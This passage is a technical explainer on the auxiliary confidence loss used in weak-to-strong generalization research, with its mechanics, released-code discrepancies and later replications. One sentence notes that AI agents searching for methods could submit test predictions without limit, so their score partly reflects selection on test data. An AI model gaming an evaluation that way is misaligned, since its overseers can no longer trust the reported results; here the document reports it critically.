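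The loss based on the product of the two models' probabilities needs no threshold, so one example's target doesn't depend on the others in its batch. It also needs no warm-up, because the target equals the weak label when the student's probability is 0.5, and the student's influence grows as it becomes more confident. Burns and colleagues suggest this loss might be adaptable to text generation. Replacing the product with the geometric mean didn't improve the loss.

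Arazo and colleagues dealt with collapse by adding a penalty to the loss and leaving the hardened predictions alone. They ran into the problem when most labels were wrong. Their method then relies on the network's own predictions for most examples, and the network can reduce its loss by predicting the same class every time. The penalty, which comes from earlier work, is

R = Σ_c π_c log(π_c / m_c)

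where π_c is the expected share of class c and m_c is the network's average probability for that class over the batch. With two equally common classes and an average prediction of m, this becomes −½ log(4m(1 − m)). It is 0 at m = 0.5, about 0.08 for the batch of four above and 0.51 at m = 0.9, and it grows without limit as m approaches 1.

This penalty is gentler than a quota. In the batch with 19 examples of class 1, a perfect student would incur a penalty of only 0.02, and none of its hardened predictions would change. The penalty also fails more easily than a quota. With 90% of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, one version of the method ended at 9.9% accuracy, about chance for ten classes, despite the penalty.

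### When the student can overrule a label

The target is T = (1 − α)w + αz. If z = 1, then T = α + (1 − α)w, which is at least α. If z = 0, then T = (1 − α)w, which is at most 1 − α. So from α = 0.5 on, the target never falls on the opposite side of one half from the hardened prediction, whatever the weak label is. (It can land exactly on one half, but only if α is exactly 0.5 and the supervisor is completely certain of the other class.)

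Below 0.5, the supervisor can still win. When z = 1, the target falls below one half if

w < (0.5 − α) / (1 − α)

At α = 0.2, a weak label below 0.375 outweighs a prediction of z = 1, and a label above 0.625 outweighs a prediction of z = 0. A hard label of 0 or 1 outweighs an opposing prediction at every α below 0.5 and is outweighed at every α above it. Reed and colleagues used α = 0.2 on MNIST, so the network's prediction could never outweigh the label on the example itself. It could only weaken the label's pull, and any further correction had to come from similar, correctly labelled digits.

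At both of the paper's maximum values of α, 0.5 and 0.75, the student's z determines which side of 0.5 the target falls on, but 0.75 leaves a margin. Suppose the student has z = 1 and the supervisor puts only 0.02 on class 1. At α = 0.5 the target is 0.51, and a small disturbance could push the prediction below 0.5. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.755.

The higher value also leaves no targets between 0.25 and 0.75. Training therefore pushes the student to be at least 75% sure of one class regardless of the evidence, so its probabilities will tend to overstate how often it is right. That doesn't matter for accuracy, but it would matter to anyone who used the probabilities to decide which answers to check.

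The appendix gives no reason for choosing 0.75. The team tuned its methods only on models smaller than GPT-4 and on eight of the datasets, so it didn't pick this value by trying several on GPT-4.

A single α for the whole batch is crude, since the student's predictions should ideally override only the wrong labels. The loss-based weights of Arazo and colleagues come closer to this. After every pass through the data, their method fits two overlapping distributions to the losses, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, to estimate the probability that each label is wrong. That probability sets the label's weight in its training target, from almost full weight for a clearly correct label to little or none for a clearly wrong one.

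The method would need changes to work with soft weak labels. Even when the student matches the label exactly, the cross-entropy is about 0.67 for a label of 0.6 and 0.20 for a label of 0.95. A high loss might therefore mean only that the supervisor was unsure. Subtracting each label's minimum loss would fix this, but a harder problem would remain. A pretrained network quickly learns structured errors, and the losses then no longer distinguish wrong labels from correct ones, as Arazo and colleagues found with clothing photographs.

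EleutherAI tried a simpler per-example rule, the *confidence-window loss*. It trains the student with plain cross-entropy but skips examples on which the student's confidence exceeds the median confidence of the weak labels. When the student confidently disagrees with a weak label, the loss therefore doesn't train it towards that label. The loss was not convincingly better than training on every example.

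### Early decisions tend to stick

In the earlier example with a weak label of 0.7 and α = 0.5, the student stayed on whichever side of the threshold it started. The formula shows when this happens in general, though Burns and colleagues don't report testing it. Take one example on its own again, with a fixed weak label and a fixed threshold. If z = 1, the prediction moves to (1 − α)w + α, and z remains 1 as long as this is above t. If z = 0, the prediction moves to (1 − α)w, and z remains 0 as long as this is not above t. Both outcomes can sustain themselves when

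(1 − α)w ≤ t < (1 − α)w + α

This range of thresholds is α wide. At α = 0.2, it includes t = 0.5 only for weak labels between 0.375 and 0.625, so a student that starts out disagreeing with a clearer label is pulled back towards it. At α = 0.5 or more, the range includes t = 0.5 for every soft label. With α = 0.75 and a weak label of 0.3, the student can settle on either class for any threshold from 0.075 up to 0.825. The example's final class then depends on which side of the threshold the student's prediction was on when α became large.

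Real training is less rigid than this, for two reasons. The first is that examples share weights. Burns and colleagues train for only two passes through the data, so each example updates the model directly just twice, and most of the change in its prediction comes from training on other examples. An isolated mistake can therefore disappear if the student handles similar examples correctly. Lock-in is mainly a danger when the student gets a whole group of similar examples wrong. If it misreads all sentences with a double negative, for example, each new one gets a target on the wrong side and reinforces the error on the others.

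Second, the median moves from batch to batch. If the student's predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the median of 32 of them typically lands within about 0.09 of one half. A prediction of 0.6 then gets z = 1 in nearly nine batches out of ten and z = 0 in the rest, so the batch of four above exaggerates how often the rule would overturn example 3. A prediction right at the typical median gets each value half of the time, so its average target is (1 − α)w + α/2, which is above one half exactly when w is. For the closest calls, then, the self-term favors neither side on average, and the target follows the weak label. The self-term consistently reinforces only the predictions that are clearly on one side of the typical median.

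### Why α starts at zero

If early decisions stick, the student should learn the task before making them. In the paper, α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. A later version of the paper by Burns and colleagues keeps this schedule, the threshold rule and both maximum values of α.

A pretrained model may be able to tell true statements from false ones, polite text from rude, and long text from short, but before fine-tuning, nothing connects its new classification head to the right distinction. The median rule makes this worse because it splits every batch in half even if the ranking is meaningless. Suppose the first predictions happen to follow text length. If α were 0.75 from the first step, every long text would get a target of at least 0.75 and every short one a target of at most 0.25. The weak labels could never move any target across 0.5, so the student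 would learn to sort texts confidently by length.

When α is near zero, the targets come almost entirely from the weak labels. These labels are wrong fairly often, but they are related to the task, so training on them can pick out which of the student's existing distinctions is relevant. As α rises, the student's own predictions can then determine more of the targets.

The best time to raise α past 0.5 depends on whether the supervisor or the student is more accurate. With hard labels, this change makes every target favor the student's hardened prediction instead of the supervisor's label. If the supervisor is right on 70% of the training examples and an untrained student on 50%, the share of targets that favor the correct answer drops from 70% to 50%. If the student has already reached 75%, the share rises to 75%. A developer with only weak labels can't measure when the student becomes more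 accurate than the supervisor, so the length of the warm-up is partly a guess. If it is too long, the student gradually picks up the supervisor's errors.

The warm-up takes up the first 20% of two passes over the data, which is 40% of the first pass, so α is already at its maximum when the student first sees the other 60% of the examples. The student can't have memorised the weak labels for these examples. Its hardened predictions on them come from pretraining and from what it has learned on other examples, and the loss needs predictions that weren't learned from the example's own weak label.

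Earlier methods trained the network on the noisy labels for much longer before bootstrapping. In one comparison, Arazo and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the data and started bootstrapping at the 105th, by which time the network had seen every wrong label about a hundred times. Their image labels had random errors, which a network learns slowly, and their network was not pretrained.

Reed and colleagues reasoned that a learner's predictions should be trusted more as it improves, which fits their suggestion of a time-dependent β. It fits less well with the larger β they were able to use on MNIST after starting from a trained network. Since β is the share of the given label in the target, a larger β, taken literally, gave the better-prepared network's own predictions less weight.

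*ProSelfLC* (2022) weights a model's own prediction by how long training has run and how decided that prediction is. Training time matters because networks are commonly found to learn meaningful patterns before they fit noise. The confidence loss gives every prediction in a batch the same α, however decided it is. One simple way to score decidedness is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. The four predictions in the worked batch would score 0.53, 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01. A method that used these scores as weights would train on examples 3 and 4 almost entirely with the supervisor's labels, whereas the confidence loss pushes hard on undecided predictions.

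*ProSelfLC* also reports that networks trained in the standard way on very noisy labels become less confident, so their soft predictions make vague targets. Hardening avoids this by turning even a prediction of 0.55 into a definite label, but that label may be little more accurate than a coin flip.

### The released code

The code that Burns and colleagues released differs from the paper in both the threshold and the warm-up. They warn that the code is "not well tested" and doesn't use exactly the same settings, but in their experience it gives qualitatively similar results when the gap between the models is large and the user averages over several runs.

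The code takes the average weak label in each batch and hardens about that share of the student's predictions to class 1, rather than always half. This is a per-batch version of the paper's advice for unbalanced data, and it can also help on balanced data. Suppose 20 of the 32 examples in a batch belong to class 1, and the supervisor gives each of them a label of 0.7 and each of the others 0.3. The average label is 0.55, so 18 examples get z = 1. A student that ranks the examples perfectly would then have two hardened predictions wrong, instead of four under the median rule. In the worked batch, the average label is 0.475, and the code gives the same z values as the median rule.

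The warm-up differs more. For the first 10% of training, the code sets α to its maximum multiplied by the fraction of training completed. It doesn't also divide by 0.1, which is needed for α to rise smoothly to the maximum. With the default maximum of 0.5, α therefore rises only to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5.

| Training completed | α in the paper, largest students | α in the paper, other students | α in the released code |
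|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Just after 10% | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 15% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| 20% and later | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The missing division looks like a slip. Without it, the first tenth of training is close to plain training, and then α jumps. With the main script's default settings, the jump comes after 63 updates, or about 2,000 examples. For example 2 in the worked batch, the target would go from 0.335 to 0.65 in a single step. In the paper, the largest students pass α = 0.5 about 13% of the way through training and the others reach it at 20%, so α reaches 0.5 sooner in the code than in the paper.

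The code starts the classification head at zero, so the first predictions are all 0.5, and so is the threshold. The code assigns ties to class 0, so all 32 hardened predictions are 0. This does no harm because α is 0 at that step. Without a warm-up, the first update would push the whole batch towards a single class, which the threshold is meant to prevent.

To save memory, EleutherAI fed the model one example at a time and updated the weights after every 32. The median of a single prediction is that prediction, which can't be greater than itself, so the paper's rule would set z to 0 every time. EleutherAI therefore compares each prediction with the median of the most recent 32. This keeps the share of class 1 near, but not exactly at, one half, and some of the 32 predictions can come from before the latest update. OpenAI's code avoids this problem by collecting the outputs for all 32 examples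 before it computes the loss.

These differences matter when comparing replications. By default, the released code switches α suddenly to 0.5 and uses a quota set by the supervisor, even for the largest students. For those students, the paper raised α gradually to 0.75 and used a quota of one half.

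## How much did the loss help on language tasks, and has that been replicated?

Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the smallest model supervised the largest. Their models' pretraining compute spanned a factor of about ten million. Researchers who later tried the loss on public models, with much smaller gaps between supervisor and student, found smaller gains, and in one case the loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor.

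### The 2023 test

The team split each of the 22 datasets in half. They trained the supervisor on the first half with true labels and used its predictions on the second half as weak labels. Examples that shared a question or a passage always went into the same half. Otherwise the supervisor would have labelled material it had partly seen, and its labels would have been more accurate than on new questions.

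Students trained for two passes over the data in batches of 32, with or without the confidence loss. The team decided when to stop training by checking each student against the weak labels on held-out examples. A developer without true labels could use the same rule, but it favours students that agree with their supervisor, so it may limit the benefit of a loss meant to encourage disagreement.

The team checked results against true labels many times during development, so those labels influenced the design of the methods. But the team did not use GPT-4 or most of the datasets for tuning, which makes the result for GPT-4, the largest student, more convincing.

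If the supervisor's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 90%, raising PGR from 0.25 to 0.8 raises the student's accuracy from 67.5% to 84%. Burns and colleagues report dramatic improvements on most of the 22 datasets, though the median gives little information about the worst of them. On many datasets, the student recovered nearly the whole gap between supervisor and ceiling, even with the smallest supervisors.

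The size of the gain depends on the supervisor. Burns and colleagues report that when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4, naive fine-tuning typically recovers about half of the performance gap, while training with the confidence loss recovers nearly 80%. That is a gain of about 0.3 in PGR, compared with about 0.55 for the smallest supervisor.

### Where the loss did not help

For the smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning. It also helped little, or hurt, when the supervisor and student were close in size. The third exception was datasets with *inverse scaling*, on which larger models eventually do worse even when trained on true labels.

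These exceptions fit how the loss works, since the student's own predictions improve the targets only if the student has become more accurate than its supervisor. A student barely larger than its supervisor has little extra knowledge to draw on, and under inverse scaling, the larger model may even be less accurate.

A developer can see in advance whether the student is much larger than the supervisor, but detecting inverse scaling requires true labels, which the developer doesn't have.

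### A comparison with prompting

*Few-shot prompting* is another alternative to the confidence loss, besides naive fine-tuning. The developer puts a few solved examples in the model's prompt instead of training it. Burns and colleagues tried this on seven of the datasets, with five examples per prompt and the supervisor's answers as the solutions.

Small students did worse with these prompts than with naive fine-tuning, while the largest students did about as well or better. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

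For the largest students, prompting with five weakly labelled examples can work as well as fine-tuning on weak labels, so naive fine-tuning is a fairly weak baseline. When the examples had true labels, prompting the largest models was competitive with full fine-tuning on many of the tasks. GPT-4 could evidently do much of this work already and needed only a few examples to indicate the task. Part of the confidence loss's gain may therefore come from protecting this ability from damage during training.

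Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting works unusually well here because the pretraining text contained similar tasks. If so, fine-tuning would compare better with prompting on tasks that no human text covers.

### Student size or mixing weight?

In the 2023 comparison, student size is confounded with the mixing weight α, which had a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all the others. The larger gain for the largest students could come from their knowledge, from the extra weight on their own predictions, or from both.

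Training GPT-4 with α = 0.5, or a smaller student with α = 0.75, would separate the effect of student size from the effect of α, but Burns and colleagues report neither experiment. They also don't say how many students counted as "largest", so it is unclear which students on their chart of PGR against size shared the same α. If the gain grows with size among students trained with α = 0.5, the difference in α can't be the whole explanation.

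The formula gives some reason to think that size matters more, at least with the weakest supervisors. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, which means that answers given with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time. A calibrated supervisor with 60% accuracy must also have an average confidence of 60%, so many of its labels will be close to 0.4 or 0.6. The table shows the target when the student's hardened prediction is 0 and the supervisor favours class 1:

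| Weak label | Target, α = 0.5 | Target, α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.24 |

When the supervisor is unsure, the target clearly favors the student's answer at either value of α. The higher value matters most when the supervisor is confidently wrong, and a very weak but calibrated supervisor should rarely be that confident. Student size is therefore more likely to be the main cause of the jump from 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though only the missing runs could confirm this.

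### The EleutherAI replication

EleutherAI tested the loss on two public models, with Qwen1.5 0.5B (about 0.5 billion parameters) as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B (about 8 billion) as the student. The team used the 2023 datasets, including two versions of the science quiz SciQ, and added two others. It excluded the four datasets on which every model was nearly perfect, which left 21.

EleutherAI's training differed somewhat from the original. Students made three passes through the data instead of two, and the team used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA probably matters little, since Burns and colleagues had tried it to limit imitation and found no improvement. The confidence loss used α = 0.5 and a threshold at the median of recent predictions. EleutherAI doesn't mention a warm-up.

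The loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. That sounds strong, because a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. But a count of wins ignores how large the differences are. EleutherAI ran two tests that take size into account:

- A paired t-test, which compares the average difference with how much the differences vary, gave p = 0.135.
- A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.079.

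The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable if the loss made no difference. Neither p-value is below the usual cut-off of 0.05, even though both tests were one-sided, so only an improvement could count as significant.

Suppose we rank the 21 differences by size, from 1 for the smallest to 21 for the largest. The loss hurt in only five comparisons, so a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.079 means that those five had an average rank of about 15, while the comparisons where it helped had an average rank of about 10. At this scale, the loss usually helped a little, but when it hurt, it tended to hurt by more. A developer who cares about the worst case might prefer not to use it.

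EleutherAI's entropy penalty and confidence-window loss weren't convincingly better than plain cross-entropy either. Of the training changes the team tried, only the auxiliary confidence loss showed possible signs of a consistent benefit. The team suggests that plain training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

### Was a small effect to be expected?

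EleutherAI argues that the 2023 results already implied that the confidence loss would have a small effect for models of this size. The team assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that training text grows in proportion to model size, which makes training compute proportional to the square of the parameter count. Llama 3 8B would then have used (8/2000)², or about 0.000016, of GPT-4's compute, and the 0.5B supervisor about 0.00000006. At those compute levels in the 2023 chart, the confidence loss and naive fine-tuning gave similar results.

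If this is right, the replication agrees with the original paper but doesn't test its main result. The estimate is rough, though, because developers often train small public models on far more text than the proportional rule implies. If that is true of Llama 3 8B, it would belong higher on OpenAI's scale, among students that the 2023 loss should have helped more, and the weak result would be stronger evidence against the loss.

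The ratio between the two models matters as well. By EleutherAI's own rule, its student had 256 times the compute of its supervisor.

### A mixed record as a baseline

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used the confidence loss as one of several baselines for their own method. The student was Qwen-14B, supervised by either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. They tested three of the 2023 datasets: SciQ, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about a short text). The strong ceilings were 93.4%, 89.9% and 89.7%, respectively.

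| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor accuracy | Naive accuracy | Confidence loss accuracy | Naive PGR | Confidence loss PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
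| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six comparisons, made no real difference in one, and clearly hurt in one, on BoolQ. It raised PGR by 0.06 on average. The gain was larger with the better supervisor (0.10) than with GPT-2 (0.02), the reverse of the 2023 pattern, but the BoolQ failure accounts for this. Without BoolQ, the average gain is 0.07 with the better supervisor and 0.11 with GPT-2, so it is again larger where the gap between supervisor and student is wider.

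The failure on BoolQ fits the condition that the student must already be more accurate than its supervisor. Plain training on GPT-2's labels left the student only one point above its supervisor, although it could reach 89.9% with true labels. The student had hardly learned the task, so making it more confident in its own predictions probably reinforced whatever it was doing instead. The product loss, which also mixes the student's predictions into the target, did even worse, with a PGR of −0.16. When Qwen-1.8B supplied better labels for the same dataset, the confidence loss helped.

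Some of these gains are small in absolute terms. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor on SciQ, a PGR gain of 0.15 is 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, because the whole gap is 9.6 points. Lang and colleagues report each result as a single number without error bars, so chance could explain some of the differences.

The confidence loss doesn't stand out from the other baselines either. One of them replaces cross-entropy with the *reverse KL divergence*, which swaps the roles of the label and the prediction in a standard measure of the difference between them. This loss, which doesn't use the student's own predictions as labels, beat naive fine-tuning in all six comparisons and beat the confidence loss on BoolQ and CosmosQA with both supervisors. The product loss, which had done much worse than the confidence loss in OpenAI's preliminary runs, was roughly level with it in four of the six comparisons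 and well ahead in one.

These experiments probably didn't use the exact 2023 loss. Lang and colleagues built on OpenAI's released code with its default settings, and they describe α as a fixed weight, usually 0.5. If they left the loss function unchanged, α jumped to 0.5 after the first tenth of training, and the threshold followed the average weak label in each batch. Either way, the default of 0.5 means the 14-billion-parameter student was trained with a lower α than the 0.75 OpenAI used for its largest models.

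### Choosing when to trust the student

Lang and colleagues propose replacing the single α with a decision for each example. A classifier estimates the probability that the student can answer correctly. If that probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples.

This method beat the confidence loss in all six comparisons. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, PGR rose from −0.11 to 0.15. Deciding case by case may therefore avoid the harm the confidence loss does when the student is hardly more accurate than its supervisor.

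But the comparison isn't even, because the classifier trains on true labels from another set of science questions called ARC. To see what this extra training does by itself, Lang and colleagues trained a student on both tasks without using the classifier to choose labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the results were:

| Dataset | Naive PGR | Confidence loss PGR | Extra labelled task only | Full method |
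|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

The extra labelled task alone matched or beat the confidence loss on all three datasets. On SciQ and BoolQ, it accounts for most of the full method's advantage over naive fine-tuning. Choosing between the two kinds of label improves results further, especially on CosmosQA, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

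### Cleaning the labels first

Uzunoğlu and colleagues remove bad labels before training instead of changing the loss. Their *trust function* is a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to estimate whether the supervisor's answer is correct. For the question-answering experiments, they trained it on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with known answers. They then kept at most 2,000 of the most trusted weak labels for each target dataset.

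The baselines don't include the auxiliary confidence loss. One has a similar name, "internal confidence", but it selects the labels the supervisor is most confident about and never uses the student's predictions. It performed about as well as selecting weak labels at random.

The table gives average accuracy over five multiple-choice datasets, three of which also appear in the 2023 test:

| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Naive | Trust filter | True labels |
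|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMo2-13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Trust filtering matched training on true labels with the Qwen models and fell 0.3 points short with the OLMo models, a small but statistically significant difference. Naive fine-tuning achieved almost nothing there, so a better method could have improved on it substantially. This experiment doesn't show how much of that improvement the confidence loss would have achieved.

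PGR can also overstate a method's benefit when the student is good from the start. By the usual formula, the two students have a PGR of 0.78 and 0.81 before any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring progress from the untrained student instead of from the supervisor. On their scale, naive fine-tuning recovers 87% of the possible improvement for the first student and 12% for the second, while PGR would be 0.97 and 0.83.

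The 2023 figure of nearly 0.8 isn't directly comparable, because OpenAI fine-tuned its supervisors on true labels and these supervisors had no such training. But like the prompting experiment, the two results suggest that a high PGR on a familiar language task can depend heavily on what the student already knew.

### Methods found by AI agents

The 2026 study in which Claude agents searched for weak-to-strong methods doesn't settle the question either, because the confidence loss wasn't among its baselines. Wen and colleagues tuned four earlier approaches: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, drawing answers out of the student without any labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents' PGR of 0.97 therefore doesn't directly measure how their methods compare with the confidence loss. The figure also partly reflects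 selection on the test data, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit.

Anthropic also reports results on new tasks. The agents' best method, which they had developed on chat preferences, reached 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging computer code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code. The confidence loss had a similar problem on BoolQ, where the student's predictions were also poor.

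### How far the follow-ups were from the original gap

Neither EleutherAI nor Lang and colleagues tested the confidence loss across a compute gap as wide as OpenAI's largest. Assuming compute grows with the square of the parameter count, Qwen-14B has about 60 times the compute of Qwen-1.8B and at most about 13,000 times that of GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. OpenAI's range was almost a thousand times wider than the larger of these gaps.

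Both teams also used α = 0.5, so their experiments provide little evidence about the setup behind the 2023 headline figure, which combined a very large student, a tiny supervisor and α = 0.75. They do show that the loss is unreliable at the scales where most researchers can test it.

The original results are also hard to check dataset by dataset, because Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names in their charts with randomly ordered numbers for confidentiality. A reader who sees the loss fail on BoolQ with Qwen-14B can't look up whether it also failed on BoolQ with GPT-4.

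## Which of the supervisor's errors does the loss correct?

Students trained with the confidence loss correct many of the supervisor's errors that they could have avoided if trained on true labels, as long as those errors are hard for them to predict. If a student can easily predict its supervisor's answers, it repeats most of the errors. Most of the evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who tracked accuracy during training, counted how often students copied right and wrong answers, and replaced the supervisor's errors with artificial ones.

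### Accuracy rises and then falls

In weak-to-strong training, a student can overfit before it has seen any example twice, because it can learn the rules behind its supervisor's errors without memorising individual examples. Its agreement with the weak labels then keeps rising while its true accuracy falls.

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. When the two models were closer in size, it typically rose throughout.

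They measured the damage by comparing the best true accuracy during training with the true accuracy at two steps that a developer could choose without true labels: the last step, and the step where the model best matches held-out weak labels.

| Training | Model pairs | Best step compared with | Extra PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | All | Last step | 15 points |
| Naive | All | Step chosen by weak labels | 10 points |
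| Naive | Large gaps | Step chosen by weak labels | 15 points |
| Confidence loss | Large gaps | Step chosen by weak labels | About 5 points |

The last two rows suggest that the loss does part of the work of good early stopping, without needing true labels. Once α is above one half, a weak label can no longer pull a settled prediction across the threshold, so further training undoes fewer of the student's early corrections. (Burns and colleagues note that picking the best of many noisy test scores slightly overstates the best accuracy, so the true cost of stopping at the wrong step may be a little smaller in every row.)

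Better stopping explains only part of the gain, though. If both students could stop at their best step, the naive student would gain 15 points and the one trained with the loss about 5, which would shrink the loss's lead by about 10 points. That lead was about 30 points when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and about 55 with the smallest supervisor. These figures cover different sets of model pairs, so the comparison is rough, but the loss probably also raises a student's best accuracy. One possible reason is that stopping ends training on every example. At its best step, a naive student has already learned some of the supervisor's errors and may not have finished learning the task. With the loss, the student can avoid fitting the wrong labels while it keeps learning from the right ones.

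EleutherAI also tried to limit overfitting by having a trained student relabel its own training data. The team trained a fresh copy of the student on the new labels, then repeated both steps. A fresh copy that learned to match the first student exactly would perform just as well, and it might overfit less if the match was imperfect. But the fresh copies weren't consistently better. EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, so there may have been little overfitting left to remove.

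### Which answers the student stops copying

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test inputs on which the two models predict the same class. A fall in agreement can be good or bad, so Burns and colleagues also measured agreement separately on the inputs the supervisor got right and on those it got wrong.

After naive fine-tuning, students' agreement with their supervisors was often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Students that copied only correct answers couldn't exceed that accuracy, so these students must have copied errors too. The confidence loss reduced agreement significantly, mainly on the questions that the supervisor got wrong. With two classes, a student that disagrees with a wrong answer must be right, so this drop is direct evidence that the loss corrects some of the supervisor's errors.

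The invented figures below show how this works on 1,000 questions, of which the supervisor gets 600 right. The students' accuracies are 67.5% and 84%, corresponding to the PGRs of 0.25 and 0.8 in the earlier example.

| | Naive student | Student with the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept, out of 600 | 555 | 560 |
| Errors copied, out of 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Errors corrected, out of 400 | 120 | 280 |
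| Agreement with supervisor | 83.5% | 68% |
| True accuracy | 67.5% | 84% |

In the second column, agreement is lower than accuracy, which means the student matches the true answers more often than it matches the supervisor's labels it was trained on. Burns and colleagues found this in a handful of the settings where the loss worked best. Both measures include the supervisor's correct answers that the student kept. Agreement also includes the supervisor's errors that the student copied, while accuracy includes those the student corrected. Agreement is therefore lower exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors.

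Larger students copied fewer errors even without the loss. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to fit its labels, and Burns and colleagues didn't stop these runs early. They found the same trend in chess and reward modelling. This trend suggests that pretrained models have trouble learning the errors of smaller ones from limited data. Earlier work on *knowledge distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, also found that models are surprisingly bad at matching each other. The largest students would have corrected some errors without the loss, so only comparing students of the same size shows what the loss adds.

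A developer without true labels can measure how often the student agrees with its supervisor, but can't tell how many of the disagreements correct the supervisor's errors. Li and Cai prove a version of this for a simple linear student. They construct two cases that can't be distinguished without true labels, because the inputs, weak labels and trained student are the same and only the true answers differ. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other.

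### Errors that the student could have avoided

The supervisor gets some questions wrong that the large model would also get wrong, even after training on true labels. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated these errors from those the large model could have avoided. They paired four supervisors of about 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained every pair on 15 of the 2023 datasets with the confidence loss. They then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor was right and whether the strong ceiling was right.

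| Supervisor | Strong ceiling | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 71.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 42.2% |
| Wrong | Wrong | About 10% |

The students corrected 72% of the supervisor's errors on examples that the ceiling got right, but only about 10% on examples that the ceiling also got wrong. That 10% may be due to chance, because about as many predictions changed when the team retrained models on a different random half of the true labels. Where the ceiling was wrong and the supervisor was right, the students agreed with the supervisor less than half the time. So they were much better at using the large model's existing abilities than at learning what only the supervisor got right.

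The paper's averages also show roughly how common each kind of error was. The supervisors were right on 79.2% of questions, the ceilings on 86.3%, and at least one of the two on 89.2%, so the ceilings shared about half of the supervisors' errors. The students corrected about 40% of all the supervisors' errors. By the rule above, the students' average agreement with the supervisors was higher than their accuracy, unlike in the best settings of 2023.

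The students corrected only 56% of the avoidable errors on the examples they had trained on, a smaller share than on new questions. Some of the copying was therefore memorisation of particular wrong labels.

Goel and colleagues also measured how similar the supervisor's and the student's errors were before weak-to-strong training. Students improved more on tasks where the errors were less similar. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

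Goel and colleagues trained every student with the confidence loss, so their results don't show how much of the correction the loss causes. They also dropped three supervisors because training on those supervisors' labels had made students less accurate on some tasks, so the averages leave out cases where the method failed.

### Equally accurate labels with different errors

Burns and colleagues found that students removed random errors easily but copied systematic ones. They used plain logistic regression on a model's features for SciQ questions, with no confidence loss.

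They also combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used only 300 features. The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. The student had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They then fine-tuned language models on several sets of labels with the same accuracy as a real weak supervisor's. In each artificial set, they started from the true labels and flipped one of the following groups:

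- random examples
- the examples with the longest prompts
- the examples with the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets, although every set had the same share of wrong labels. Students trained on a real supervisor's labels often improved at first and then learned its errors. They overfitted much faster when the labels were flipped on the longest prompts, presumably because prompt length is easy to detect. When the flips were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors followed no rule they could learn.

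Burns and colleagues report that the confidence loss reduced late overfitting to a real supervisor's errors. They also conclude that it can help when errors are easy to imitate, but they give no overall figure for its effect on each kind of flip.

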